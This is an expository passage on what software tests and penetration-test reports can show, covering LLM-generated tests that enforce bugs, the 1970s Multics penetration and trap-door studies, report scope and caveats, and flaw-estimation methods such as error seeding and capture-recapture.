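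Holmes later co-wrote a reply to his own study. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, argue that holding suite size fixed is a mistake. Developers add tests to cover more of the program, so size and coverage grow together, and large suites with low coverage hardly exist in practice. In their data on 231 real faults, suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault. They also describe Gopinath's earlier study of 250 Java projects, in which coverage correlated strongly with the detection of artificial faults.

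The reply is convincing for a developer deciding whether to write more tests, since tests that raise coverage will probably catch more faults. It is less reassuring to a customer who hears that a product passed its tests with 90% coverage, because two test suites with that coverage can differ a lot in what they catch. Gopinath also found a weaker correlation for automatically generated tests than for developer-written ones.

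### Tests written by language models

Developers can now ask a language model to write their tests. Commonly, a tool gives the model some new code, prompts it for tests that run the uncovered lines, and keeps a test only if it passes. A developer whose new test fails will ask whether the code or the test is wrong, but the tool is built on the assumption that the code is right, so it either repairs the test or discards it.

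This is test-to-pass without the specification. If the code for wage advances accepts a request for −$100, the model may write a test that counts a rise in the balance to $600 as correct. The test passes, coverage goes up, and the code clears the gate.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They started from 145 real changes to three open-source Python libraries and planted small faults that the libraries' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write tests for the faulty code, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version:

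| Result of the model's test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault (passes only on the faulty code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault (passes only on the correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Such a test also does harm when someone fixes the fault, because it then fails on the correct code and makes the fix look like a mistake. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still required the faulty behavior at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed.

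The figures come from one model and from artificial faults, and a stronger model might do better. But even the small share of tests that revealed a fault overstates what the usual tools would find, because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision. The usual tools discard such tests, so no test they keep can reveal a fault in the code it was written for, however capable the model is.

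Telling the model what the code is supposed to do helps somewhat. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives an example in which a model first wrote a test that treated a bug as correct behavior, then wrote one that caught the bug when given a short description of the function. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests based on a written specification detect more faults, but people still have to check that the expected answers are right. Coverage can't replace that check. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage correlated strongly with bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but only weakly when the code contained bugs.

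The most favourable result for the models comes from *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026). Tests by a model that could look up relevant parts of the project detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%). However, the model's tests were of the kind written when a developer fixes a bug, by which time someone knows where it is, and the human tests were general-purpose. The result is a good reason to have a model write the regression test after a repair, but a much weaker reason to trust a clean result from a model's tests of code in which nobody has found a bug yet.

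## What the first penetration studies found

A time-sharing computer serves many people at once, so its operating system has to keep each user out of the others' files. In the late 1960s the US military wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine, and teams of experts, nicknamed tiger teams, began attacking time-sharing systems to see whether the systems could keep secrets. Walker reported in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980) that the teams had penetrated every commercial system they attacked.

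That record is a collection of individual cases. Nobody chose the systems at random, and a team that failed to get in had little to write up. Walker worked for the Defense Department and was arguing for a new kind of operating system, so he had a reason to stress the successes. But many successes never became public. In *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective printed with their 1974 study, Karger and Schell complain that managers of penetrated systems rarely let anyone release the details. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they do show how experts got in and how much work it took.

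### The Ware report asks for an attack

The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) is usually called the Ware report, after Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who chaired the task force that produced it. The task force began work in 1967 with members from intelligence agencies, universities and computer companies. It concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal, but not an open one that also serves uncleared users over unprotected lines.

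The task force did not expect testing to settle whether a system was secure. Operating systems were too large to test under every set of conditions, and the most serious software risk was probably a loophole that the designers had not foreseen. The task force therefore wanted experts to inspect each system as well as test it, and to certify its design, its installation and any later changes. Inspectors would list every component that security depended on, estimate how likely each was to fail, and combine the estimates into a probability that the system would leak information. This plan was optimistic, because the task force also wrote that such probabilities were very difficult to predict.

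The Defense Science Board report also says that certification must include a deliberate attempt to penetrate the system. Designers of shared computers had learned that users chain actions in ways nobody foresaw, sometimes with disastrous results. The attackers had to be technically competent and could not belong or answer to the design group or the agency running the system. If the data were sensitive enough, some attacks should be unannounced.

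### A monitor small enough to check

James Anderson, who had sat on Ware's technical panel, wrote the Air Force's 1972 planning study on computer security. The Anderson report, as Karger and Schell summarize it, proposed a reference monitor, a combination of hardware and software that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
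- Every reference to data goes through it.
- It is small enough for someone to prove it correct.

The payslip flaw shows why this is attractive. When every page of the payroll product does its own permission check, a programmer can create such a flaw by forgetting just one. If pages could fetch payslips only through a single checking module, a reviewer could study that module completely and worry much less about the pages.

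Commercial operating systems of the time met none of these conditions. Their makers tried to prevent tampering and failed. They also built in bypasses for maintenance, such as an IBM tool nicknamed Superzap. The systems were also far too large for a proof.

Engineers call the software at the heart of a reference monitor a security kernel. Walker writes that even with a proof about the kernel, a mistake in the security policy, the detailed specification, the program, the compiler's translation of it or the hardware could compromise the system. In 1980 nobody could verify a compiler, so he relied on rigorous testing for that part.

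### The attack on Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold and MIT had helped develop. Its designers had made security a main goal from the start, in 1965, and Karger and Schell considered it the most secure operating system available. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to use it at the same time. When the Air Force proposed a project to strengthen it, Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, attacked it to provide evidence that it wasn't. They also wanted to find out whether a reference monitor was practical for Multics.

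The testers tried to read or change protected data without the staff noticing, as a foreign agent would. They had less than half of one person's time, so they aimed to find only one flaw each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They could read the source code, as any user at MIT could, and they practised on a duplicate machine at an Air Force centre before attacking MIT's. When an early attempt crashed the system, the staff blamed a disk error.

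Multics had eight levels of privilege, called rings. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. Karger and Schell estimated the working hours that each attack took:

| What the attackers could do | What made it possible | Hours to find | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or write data without permission | The processor skipped its check for one exact arrangement of instructions | 60 | 73 |
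| Make ring 0 write to forbidden places | Ring 0 checked one address and then used another | 1 | 30 |
| Jump into the middle of privileged code | Privileged code trusted an address that the user had set | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Store data in ring 0 | The same code trusted a second address that the user had set | 0.5 | 88.5 |
| Pose as any user, including the administrator | The flaws above let them overwrite the stored identity | 5 | 15 |
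| Copy the file of enciphered passwords | They posed as an administrator | 1 | 30 |
| Plant a hidden way back in | They posed as a member of the library staff | 5 | 18 |

The Multics penetration took a total of 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time. The testers judged that the work needed only a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics.

Karger and Schell found the hardware flaw during a test whose main result was clean. Their program tried one of 22 sensitive or forbidden operations about once a minute, to see whether failing components would ever let one through. They detected no such failure in 1,100 hours and nearly 70,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one per 370 hours. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed the arrangement of instructions that made the processor skip its check.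 Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification to MIT's machine, which engineers had then made at every other site. The 1,100 hours provided good evidence about component failures but almost none about design mistakes. A proof about the kernel's software would not have revealed this flaw either.

### The flaw hypothesis method

Testers call the general technique the flaw hypothesis method. Karger and Schell followed a similar procedure, and the flaw that let them store data in ring 0 is a good illustration of the steps:

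1. **Study the design.** Multics had once locked a register that held the location of the user's working storage, so ring 0 code could rely on it. The designers later unlocked it because the lock made some programming languages very hard to implement.
2. **List suspected flaws.** Some ring 0 code might still assume that the register was locked. The designers had begun an audit to find such code but never finished it, so Karger and Schell guessed that they had missed something.
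3. **Rank the suspicions.** Testers start with flaws that are likely to exist, would give an attacker a lot of control and are cheap to check. This one would score well on all three.
4. **Test them.** Reading the code showed that a privileged routine saved data wherever the register pointed. An attack on the duplicate machine confirmed that a user could point it into ring 0.
5. **Generalize from the flaws that turn out to be real.** The same routine also trusted another address from the user. Its authors had written it for the safety of ring 0, and someone had later moved it out to ring 4 to save time. Any other code with that history would be worth checking.

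Other teams also generalized from individual break-ins. Walker writes that by the early 1970s there were long lists of the ways penetrators had broken in, and that researchers were writing programs to search for the patterns behind them.

A clean result from this method means that the testers worked from a list of suspected flaws and confirmed none. To find a given flaw, they have to think of it, get to it before time runs out and recognize it when they test for it. If the chances of these steps are 70%, 80% and 90%, they have about a 50% chance of finding the flaw. That chance is 90% for a flaw they tested for and zero for one they never thought of. A customer therefore learns much more from the list, including the suspected flaws that the testers had no time to check, than from the clean result alone.

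Karger and Schell stopped their study of Multics once they had examples of flaws. They had not examined input and output, process management or the administrative interfaces, and they had no doubt that more flaws existed.

### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

A trap door is a hidden way around a system's security controls. An intruder who uses an accidental flaw to plant one can still get in after someone repairs the flaw. Karger and Schell wanted to know whether quality assurance would catch a trap door and whether Honeywell would distribute it to customers. Two of the trap doors they planted, on successive models of the Multics computer, bear on these questions.

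On the older model, the 645, they altered a routine for checking device names. They changed only the compiled code, so the alteration did not appear in any source listing. They also reset the file's modification date, because the library staff checked those dates. After its normal work, the routine now compared the 72 bits following one of its inputs with a secret key. If they matched, it used ring 0 privileges to copy any word of memory the caller chose to any location the caller chose. Otherwise it behaved as before.

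The key hid the trap door from quality assurance for the same reason that Irvine's secret login is so hard to find. Testers would see nothing odd without the key, and they could not try all of the roughly 4.7 × 10²¹ possible keys. Realistic usage tests would not help, since no ordinary user would supply the key. A coverage target would not help much either, because a tool that works from the source code cannot measure coverage of instructions that exist only in the compiled version. Someone could have found the change by comparing the compiled code with the compiler's listing bit by bit. Karger and Schell later judged quality assurance and authorized hacking "utterly useless" for detecting malicious software with a key that the testers don't know.

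This trap door never reached customers. Karger and Schell briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine, which erased the change.

Karger and Schell planted the other trap door in the software for the new model, the 6180, on the development system at MIT. They made it harmless by leaving it unusable unless someone changed one instruction. Honeywell distributed it, and they verified that it had arrived on the Air Force's machine in the basement of the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, writing that they had inserted a change which "could have included a trap door" into software bound for every 6180 site. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when someone doing an intensive security audit at General Motors noticed a routine returning a strange error.

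This was only one attempt, so it can't show how often a vendor would miss such a change. It does show that clean results from the vendor's quality assurance are weak evidence against deliberate tampering, even when the tampering is fairly crude and an error reveals it, as happened here.

Recompiling everything from source may not remove the trap door. Karger and Schell pointed out that an intruder could alter the compiler to reinsert the trap door each time, and to reinsert the alteration whenever someone recompiled the compiler itself. Thompson later did this in Unix, and in his lecture he credited an "unknown Air Force document", which was their report.

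### A vendor announces that Multics is certified

On 14 September 1973, the Air Force evaluators displayed an unauthorized message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix to demonstrate a new flaw in the 6180. It had taken them less than five hours to find, confirm and exploit the flaw.

The message quoted a Honeywell press release. According to Karger and Schell, the release said that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" its security. They say the release was inaccurate and that Honeywell had not cleared it with the Air Force, although its contract required it to. They could no longer find the articles that carried the release, so they were relying on memory nearly 30 years later. But their 1974 report contradicts the claim, concluding that Multics was "not certifiably secure", though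 usable for Secret and Top Secret work if all the users were trustworthy to some degree. Honeywell did not identify the cause of the new flaw until March 1974.

The release would have been wrong even if Honeywell had fixed every flaw the evaluators reported. A list of repaired flaws is evidence only that those flaws are gone. Certification requires examining the whole system against a standard, which nobody had done.

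### The case against penetrating and patching

"Penetrate and patch" is the practice of attacking a system, fixing the flaws this reveals, then attacking it again. Schell and Walker argued that this would never produce a system the military could trust with secrets.

Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that the weakness of existing systems was fundamental, so patches could not correct it. In Multics, for example, MIT closed the argument-checking flaw by banning the kind of address that the attack used, which did not solve the general problem of checking what users pass to ring 0. The 6180's new hardware eliminated the flaws they had found in the 645, but a cursory look at its software turned up others, including one that gave an attacker the same powers as an old flaw.

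Walker thought that lists of known flaws helped programmers avoid old mistakes, but he denied that finding none of those flaws in a system could justify trusting it: "There will always be that one remaining flaw that has not yet been discovered." An intruder who knows of a flaw in a computer system can generally use it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of detection, whereas a burglar has to get past a fence and then a lock while a watchman makes his rounds. Removing nine flaws out of ten may therefore not slow the intruder down at all.

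Bayes' rule supports the conclusion that a clean penetration test did not show a system was secure, at least for systems at the time of the first studies. If tiger teams had broken into every system they tried, a buyer could reasonably assume a 99% probability that the next one had a serious flaw. After a clean result from a team that finds such flaws 90% of the time, that probability would still be 91%.

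The argument is weaker against using penetration to evaluate a system, as Ware's task force had wanted to do. Its members saw an independent attack as one part of certification, alongside inspection, and did not suggest that it could replace good design. An attack can also refute a vendor's claim. Karger and Schell's own attack on Multics did this well, and their table of hours gave the Air Force a rough idea of how much work an enemy would need to do to break in. In 2002 they agreed that penetration testing can find flaws for repair, and one of them was by then working in an IBM laboratory that did such testing. They objected only to treating a team's failure to find flaws as proof that there were none.

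Schell and Walker wanted a security kernel. The Air Force started to build one for Multics with Honeywell, MIT and the MITRE Corporation, but ordered the work to stop in August 1976. Multics received more modest improvements, which in 1985 earned it a middling grade under the Orange Book, the government's later scheme for rating secure systems. Walker hoped that a few working kernels would persuade manufacturers to develop their own. Some did, but Karger and Schell report that the major vendors' mainstream products largely ignored the technology. Vendors said customers would not pay for it, while customers said nobody had offered it. Most buyers therefore continued to judge security by quality assurance tests and attacks by hired testers.

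## What a penetration test report does and does not claim

What a clean report can mean depends largely on the contract between a company and the testers it hires, which sets out what they may attack, how and for how long. A reader can learn very little from the name of the service. CREST (2023), a not-for-profit body that accredits testing companies, complains in its standard for a "defensible" penetration test that many people think auditing, penetration testing and red teaming are the same thing, and that nobody has the right to define the term or police its use. So two vendors can both pass "a penetration test" after very different amounts of scrutiny.

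Naming a standard in the contract is of limited help. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which a group of practitioners launched between 2009 and 2011, was an early attempt to define what a test should include, but CREST reports that nobody has maintained it since 2011. CREST's own standard covers who may plan, carry out and sign off a test, but leaves the method to the testing company and the choice of targets to the company and its client.

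### What the client and the testers agree

The client and the testers first agree on a scope, which lists what the testers may attack. CREST gives the example of a web application running on a cloud provider's machines. The testing company has to explain how vulnerabilities could arise in the application, the infrastructure, the management layer, and the hardware and firmware. The client can then order a test of everything, or only of the authorization check in one function, and either test would meet the standard.

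They also write rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test". The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017), written for businesses that handle payment cards, lists questions for the two sides to settle, including when testing may take place, how to treat old systems that react badly to automated scans, and what to do if the testers discover that a real intruder has already broken in.

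The rules should also state the conditions that end the test, which the PCI Security Standards Council calls "success criteria". Its examples include seeing restricted data, taking over a device that administrators use, and "No compromise of the target systems". The last example shows that the client and the testers can agree in advance to count a clean result as a success. Myers would not count it as one, because he held that a test succeeds only when it finds an error.

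The client also decides how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test the client tells them nothing about the system beforehand, in a white-box test it gives them full details, and in a gray-box test it gives them some. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) points out that attackers can take whatever time they need, while a shortage of time often narrows the scope of a test. This weakens the usual argument for a black-box test, which is that it is realistic because attackers don't get a briefing. Telling the testers how the system works makes up for some of the months that an attacker could spend finding out. The PCI Security Standards Council says that white-box and gray-box tests give more accurate and comprehensive results, and that a black-box test may cost more to reach the same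 standard.

In the payroll product, this choice largely determines whether the testers find the payslip flaw, because testers given only the web address may spend their ten days trying to get past the login page.

Clients also forbid some methods. They may rule out attacks that could knock the service offline, or allow certain tools only at night. Scarfone and colleagues note that attackers have no such constraints and use whatever techniques they think necessary.

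### From the findings to the summary letter

The PCI Security Standards Council's outline for a penetration test report has sections for the scope, methods, restrictions and findings, plus a narrative of how the testing went. The Council recommends including weaknesses that the testers noticed but did not exploit. CREST also asks for a statement of the coverage achieved and a timeline of the testers' main activities, with logs available on request. The logs should include failed attempts to gain access, which are most of the evidence when the result is clean.

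The client then repairs what it can, and the testers return for a retest. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, the retest is meant to confirm that the repairs removed the original risk. If the repairs take a long time, the client may need a new test. "No open findings" after a retest therefore describes the repairs and does not count as a second clean test of the whole product.

Under CREST's standard, a qualified person or a company officer signs off the test to attest that the testers followed their company's approved method and covered the agreed scope. CREST defines "defensible" as reasonable assurance that the way the testers conducted the test "will be resistant to legal challenge", so a defensible test can still miss a serious flaw.

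A full report contains details that would help an attacker, so a vendor may prefer to send customers a one-page summary letter. Suppose the payroll company's letter reads, "An independent firm tested our platform in March and all significant findings are resolved." The letter leaves out the scope, the restrictions and the failed attempts, so the customer can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), which covers threat-led tests of financial firms, is better on this point because it puts the limitations in the summary for the board.

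### What the usual cautions mean

Most reports include a few standard cautions, each referring to a different gap in the evidence, though they are easy to skip as legal padding.

A penetration test's results apply only at a point in time. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment "a snapshot of security at a given point in time". If a company releases a new version of its software every week, its customers are soon using code that the testers never saw. *What is a penetration test?* (2023), posted under the name lesley2224 for a British regional cyber resilience center, says that a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested components have no "common or publicly known vulnerabilities" at the time. Even if those components don't change, somebody may publish a new vulnerability in one of them the next day.

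The report is also limited because the testers examined only a sample. Suppose the payroll product has 200 pages, and the testers check permissions on 40 of them, chosen at random. If ten pages lack a permission check, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If only the payslip page lacks one, the chance is 20%. Sampling is therefore more likely to expose a mistake that the programmers made repeatedly than one they made once.

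Sampling works better when the items are nearly identical. Scarfone and colleagues think that scanning a small sample of computers can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, especially if the same people manage them and configure them alike. Two hundred pages written by a dozen programmers are not that similar, so testing a few of them reveals less about the rest.

Exclusions are parts of the system or kinds of attack that the testers left out. Some are reasonable because other people are responsible for testing those parts. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, for example, the scope may leave out a cloud provider's infrastructure, and an off-the-shelf web application does not usually need its own application test. The client then needs the other party's evidence as well. But if the client excluded an old server because a test might crash it, that risk won't deter an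 attacker, and there may be no other evidence about the server's security.

Finally, reports disclaim any warranty that the testers found everything. This one applies even inside the scope, because the testers' detection rate is below 100%. The standards differ in how firmly they put it:

- Scarfone and colleagues write that testing "does not provide a comprehensive evaluation of the security posture of an organization".
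- The PCI Security Standards Council writes that thorough testing "may not always guarantee exhaustive identification" of every weakness. Its example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Finding this flaw in one part of an application may not reveal the other places where it occurs.
- CREST writes that its test "will not guarantee an organisation is free from cyber security risks", and that most practitioners would deny that any system is ever "secure" in an absolute sense.

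CREST's wording is the clearest, but it isn't consistent. Its list of goals a client might set includes "positive assurance" that nobody can disclose or change information without authorization. Irvine showed that no tester can establish a universal claim of this kind.

The disclaimer of warranty is the least useful of these cautions to a customer, because it is equally true of good and bad tests. A specific limitation, such as "we tested 40 of 200 pages", is much more informative.

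Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which calls a penetration test "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system". The same entry compares a test to a financial audit. A company's own staff should look for vulnerabilities all year, as its accountants track spending all year, and the outsiders check that the process works. A clean two-week test means more if the company also scans and patches its systems constantly, which is a good reason to ask the payroll company what it does in the other 50 weeks.

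### A clean report, annotated

Suppose the payroll company's report opens with the headline "The application is secure against external attack." The rest of the report is honest and fairly detailed. The left column below summarizes it, and the right column lists what each line leaves untested.

| Line in the report | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Two testers worked from 2 to 13 March 2026 on release 5.1. | Release 5.2, which went out on 16 March and added wage advances. |
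| The scope was the web application. | The phone app, the office network, and the interface through which customers' systems send timesheets. |
| The testers had two employee accounts and one manager account, all at one test customer. | Whether a user at one customer can reach another customer's data, and what a payroll administrator's account can do. |
| They worked on a test copy with invented data. | Any settings that differ on the live system. |
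| They checked 40 of about 200 pages by hand and ran an automated scanner on the rest. | Permission flaws on the other 160 pages. The scanner doesn't know whose payslip is whose. |
| The client ruled out attacks on availability and any contact with staff. | Whether an attacker could shut the service down on payday, or get a password by phoning the help desk. |
| The client's web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, shut the testers out for two days. | Whatever they would have tried on those days, and whether the application would be safe if an attacker got past the filter. |
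| They found four low-severity flaws, and a retest on 18 March confirmed three repairs. | Whether an attacker could combine the low-severity flaws into a serious attack, and whether the repairs broke anything else. |

The headline is wrong in almost every word. The testers examined part of the application, did not exactly attack it from outside, since they had accounts, and could not have shown that it was "secure". Here is a version that the evidence supports:

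> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, two testers with employee and manager accounts at one customer tried to reach other people's pay data in a test copy of release 5.1. They tried this by hand on the 40 pages listed in the appendix and did not succeed. A firewall blocked them for two of the ten days. They found four low-severity flaws, and the company has repaired three. They did not test later releases, the separation between customers, the phone app, the timesheet interface or the staff.

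Every sentence describes something the testers did, saw or left out. The sales team won't like it, but it is more useful to the prospective customer. If the payslip page is in the appendix, she has strong evidence that release 5.1 doesn't have the payslip flaw, because the testers had two employee accounts. Otherwise, she has hardly any. She has no evidence about wage advances, which could have all five flaws that a test-to-pass would miss.

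The gap in testing that should worry her most concerns the separation between customers, because her 4,000 employees' bank details will be stored in a system that other companies also use. Testing that separation would not take long. For systems that several customers share, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends giving the tester an account with the same permissions as a customer's and checking whether it can reach other customers' data. The council also recommends preventing active defenses such as the firewall from interfering with the test, because the purpose is to find out whether the application itself is vulnerable.

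*The Validity of Penetration Tests* (Michel, 2017) lists nine questions for buyers to ask about any report. Readers can answer several of them from the table, including what the client excluded and whether the testers worked on the live system. The table doesn't show how skilled the testers were, or whether the company commissioned the test in order to sell something.

### Strong product or weak test?

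People in the industry read a clean report in two opposite ways. Synack's *Don’t Worry. Zero Vulnerabilities From a Penetration Test Is a Good Thing* takes it as a sign of maturity, because the client may have good defenses, cooperative developers and a habit of learning from earlier tests. Synack adds that one clean test doesn't guarantee lasting security. Cyver's *Why “Clean” Pentest Results Often Signal a Testing Gap* (2026) takes it as a sign of a weak test. Cyver argues that modern systems are so complex that they are very unlikely to have no vulnerabilities, and that the scope was probably too narrow, the time too short or the work too automated.

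Both companies sell penetration testing services, and both posts end by recommending their own. Neither post contains any data. Synack's argument reassures clients who paid for a test that found no flaws, while Cyver's encourages them to try another supplier.

Both posts imagine a report with no findings. Cyver's argument is strongest for such a report, because a large product almost certainly has some minor flaws. It is weaker for a report like the payroll company's, which lists four minor flaws, because a product can easily have no serious flaws that a tester could find. Cyver would reply that minor flaws can combine. In its example, a user can see slightly more data than intended, and a badly set permission elsewhere turns this into access to sensitive records. That is a good reason to read the minor findings, but it doesn't show that most clean reports are wrong about serious flaws.

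Bayes' rule shows that the two readings are compatible. Imagine 200 products, 100 with a serious flaw and 100 without. Half of each group gets a strong test, which finds the flaw 90% of the time when there is one, and the other half gets a weak test, which finds it 10% of the time. All 100 sound products get clean reports, as do 5 of the 50 flawed products given the strong test and 45 of the 50 given the weak one.

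That makes 150 clean reports. Of these, 100 (67%) are for sound products, compared with 50% of products overall, so Synack is right that a clean report is good news. Cyver is also right that it should raise doubts about the test, because 95 of the 150 (63%) come from weak tests, compared with 50% of tests overall. If 95% of the products had a serious flaw, about 86% of the clean reports would come from weak tests, and about 90% would be for products with a serious flaw.

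In the first example, 9% of the products with a clean report from the strong test are flawed, compared with 47% for the weak test. A customer should therefore spend less time on the result and more on finding out how good the test was.

### How good were these testers?

That is hard to find out. NCC Group, another testing company, writes that the quality of penetration tests "still varies greatly", though it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, given how widely the professionals in Myers's experiment varied. Asking the testers probably won't help, since Basili and Selby's functional testers could not judge their own results.

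Neither CREST's minimum contents for a report nor the PCI Security Standards Council's outline includes the testers' detection rate. Both organizations look at credentials instead. CREST requires evidence that everyone involved was suitably qualified, and it recognizes testers' certificates only if the exam had a practical, lab-based part. This is sensible, because a practical exam is a little like a positive control, in that the examiners presumably know what flaws are in the machines the candidate attacks. But passing shows only that a tester could find enough of the exam's flaws that day, which doesn't give the probability that she would find a missing permission check among 200 pages of payroll software.

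The PCI Security Standards Council adds that certificates aren't enough, and suggests asking how long the testers have worked, whether they have tested organizations of similar size, and whether they know the technology involved. A customer can ask these questions too, and the answers are better evidence than the report's headline.

### Why compliance rewards passing

A company has a reason to hire good testers and help them if it wants a test for its own use, but a reason to do the opposite if it needs a certificate. Michel, who tests systems for the security company Coalfire but was giving his own opinions, says that compliance lets a company into markets it could not otherwise enter. His main example is FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, which opened up federal IT spending. The company that needs the approval also chooses and pays its auditor, which he compares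 to letting students grade their own work.

The easiest way to pass is to narrow the scope, because testers can't find flaws in systems they may not attack. Michel has seen clients leave out the systems that controlled access to everything else. In one extreme case, the testers received two internet addresses to represent the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. He says such companies still gain accreditation, and are then confused when testers with a wider scope later break in. These are one tester's experiences, so they can't show how common the practice is.

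The guidance for payment cards includes some protections against this. It was written for version 3.2 of the PCI Data Security Standard, which required the scope to include the whole perimeter around cardholder data and any critical systems. The testers could be employees, but they had to be organizationally separate from the people who managed those systems. The company had to repeat the test at least once a year and after any significant change.

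The company still had a lot of discretion. It defined which systems were critical and had a large say in which changes were significant. Social engineering, meaning attempts to trick staff into helping an attacker, was optional.

The rules on repairs also make the final report less informative. A company must correct the exploitable vulnerabilities that the testers find, and the testers then check again. This improves security, but a company with one flaw and a company with thirty can both finish with a clean retest. A customer who sees only the final result can't tell them apart, so they should ask for the original findings and the dates of both tests. The PCI Security Standards Council's outline for a retest report includes these.

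Pressure to pass affects developers as well. A practitioner writing for SANS says that when a penetration test is the last hurdle before a launch, it is natural for the development team to give the testers as little information and cooperation as possible, since a serious finding would delay the release. The team can even defend this as realism. The practitioner thinks that passing a short black-box test under these conditions "doesn't mean much" and calls it "pretend security", a phrase from the software security author Gary McGraw.

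Compliance rules probably still do more good than harm, because many companies would not pay for any test without them, and even a narrow test can find flaws. But the rules mostly require companies to have a test done and deal with its findings, so nobody has a strong reason to find out how much the testers missed.

Michel contrasts this with how the US Air Force checks the technicians who calibrate its measuring equipment. Quality assessors independently verify 5% of each technician's output, and any discrepancy leads to an investigation in which the technician must repeat the work. Laboratories that fall short lose their certification, and the Air Force rechecks their past work. In 2017 Michel knew of no information security compliance framework with equivalent standards. In an equivalent check for penetration tests, a second team would repeat a sample of the first team's work and compare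 the findings.

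## Estimating remaining flaws from planted flaws and overlapping finds

When a second team repeats part of a test, the overlap between the two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Another way to estimate this is to plant flaws before the test and count how many the testers find. The arithmetic for both methods comes from biologists, who use it to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly.

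### Planting flaws

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea of planting flaws to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM. In this method, called error seeding, someone adds known flaws to a program without telling the testers where they are. Suppose the payroll company plants 50 flaws, and its testers find 40 of them along with 24 native flaws, which were already there. The testers found 80% of the planted flaws. If they also found 80% of the native ones, the program had 24/0.8 = 30 native flaws, and 6 remain.

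The estimate of 6 remaining flaws is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, based on 40 finds out of 50, runs from about 66% to 90%, so anywhere from 3 to 12 native flaws could easily remain. The company also has to remove all 50 planted flaws, including the ten that nobody found. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a course page, repeats SWEBOK's warning about "the obvious risk of leaving them there".

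A harder problem is planting flaws that are as difficult to find as the native ones. Briand and colleagues cite a textbook by Musa and others, who thought that seeding gave inaccurate estimates because planted flaws are much easier to find. If the payroll testers caught 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the native ones, the 24 native flaws they found would be out of a total of 60, leaving 36 instead of 6.

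*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports more encouraging results. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran, on average, before failing. Some planted errors and some native ones were extremely hard to find, which supports the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, and occasionally a planted error corrected a native one. Testers can therefore plant realistic flaws, but a company that plants only obvious ones will underestimate how many real flaws remain.

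### Comparing two reviewers' lists

In 1973 Basin found a way to estimate the remaining flaws without planting any. He had two testers examine the same program and treated the first tester's finds as if they were planted flaws. Biologists call the method capture-recapture because they catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20 flaws. If she found half of all the flaws, her 15 must be half of 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of them are shared:

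total flaws ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the reviewers found 25 different flaws, so 5 of the 30 remain unseen. If they had shared only 3 flaws, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. They would have found 32 of those, leaving 68 unseen.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the number of unseen flaws directly by multiplying the number that only the first reviewer found by the number that only the second found, then dividing by the number that both found. This gives 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 in the first case and 17 × 12 / 3 = 68 in the second.

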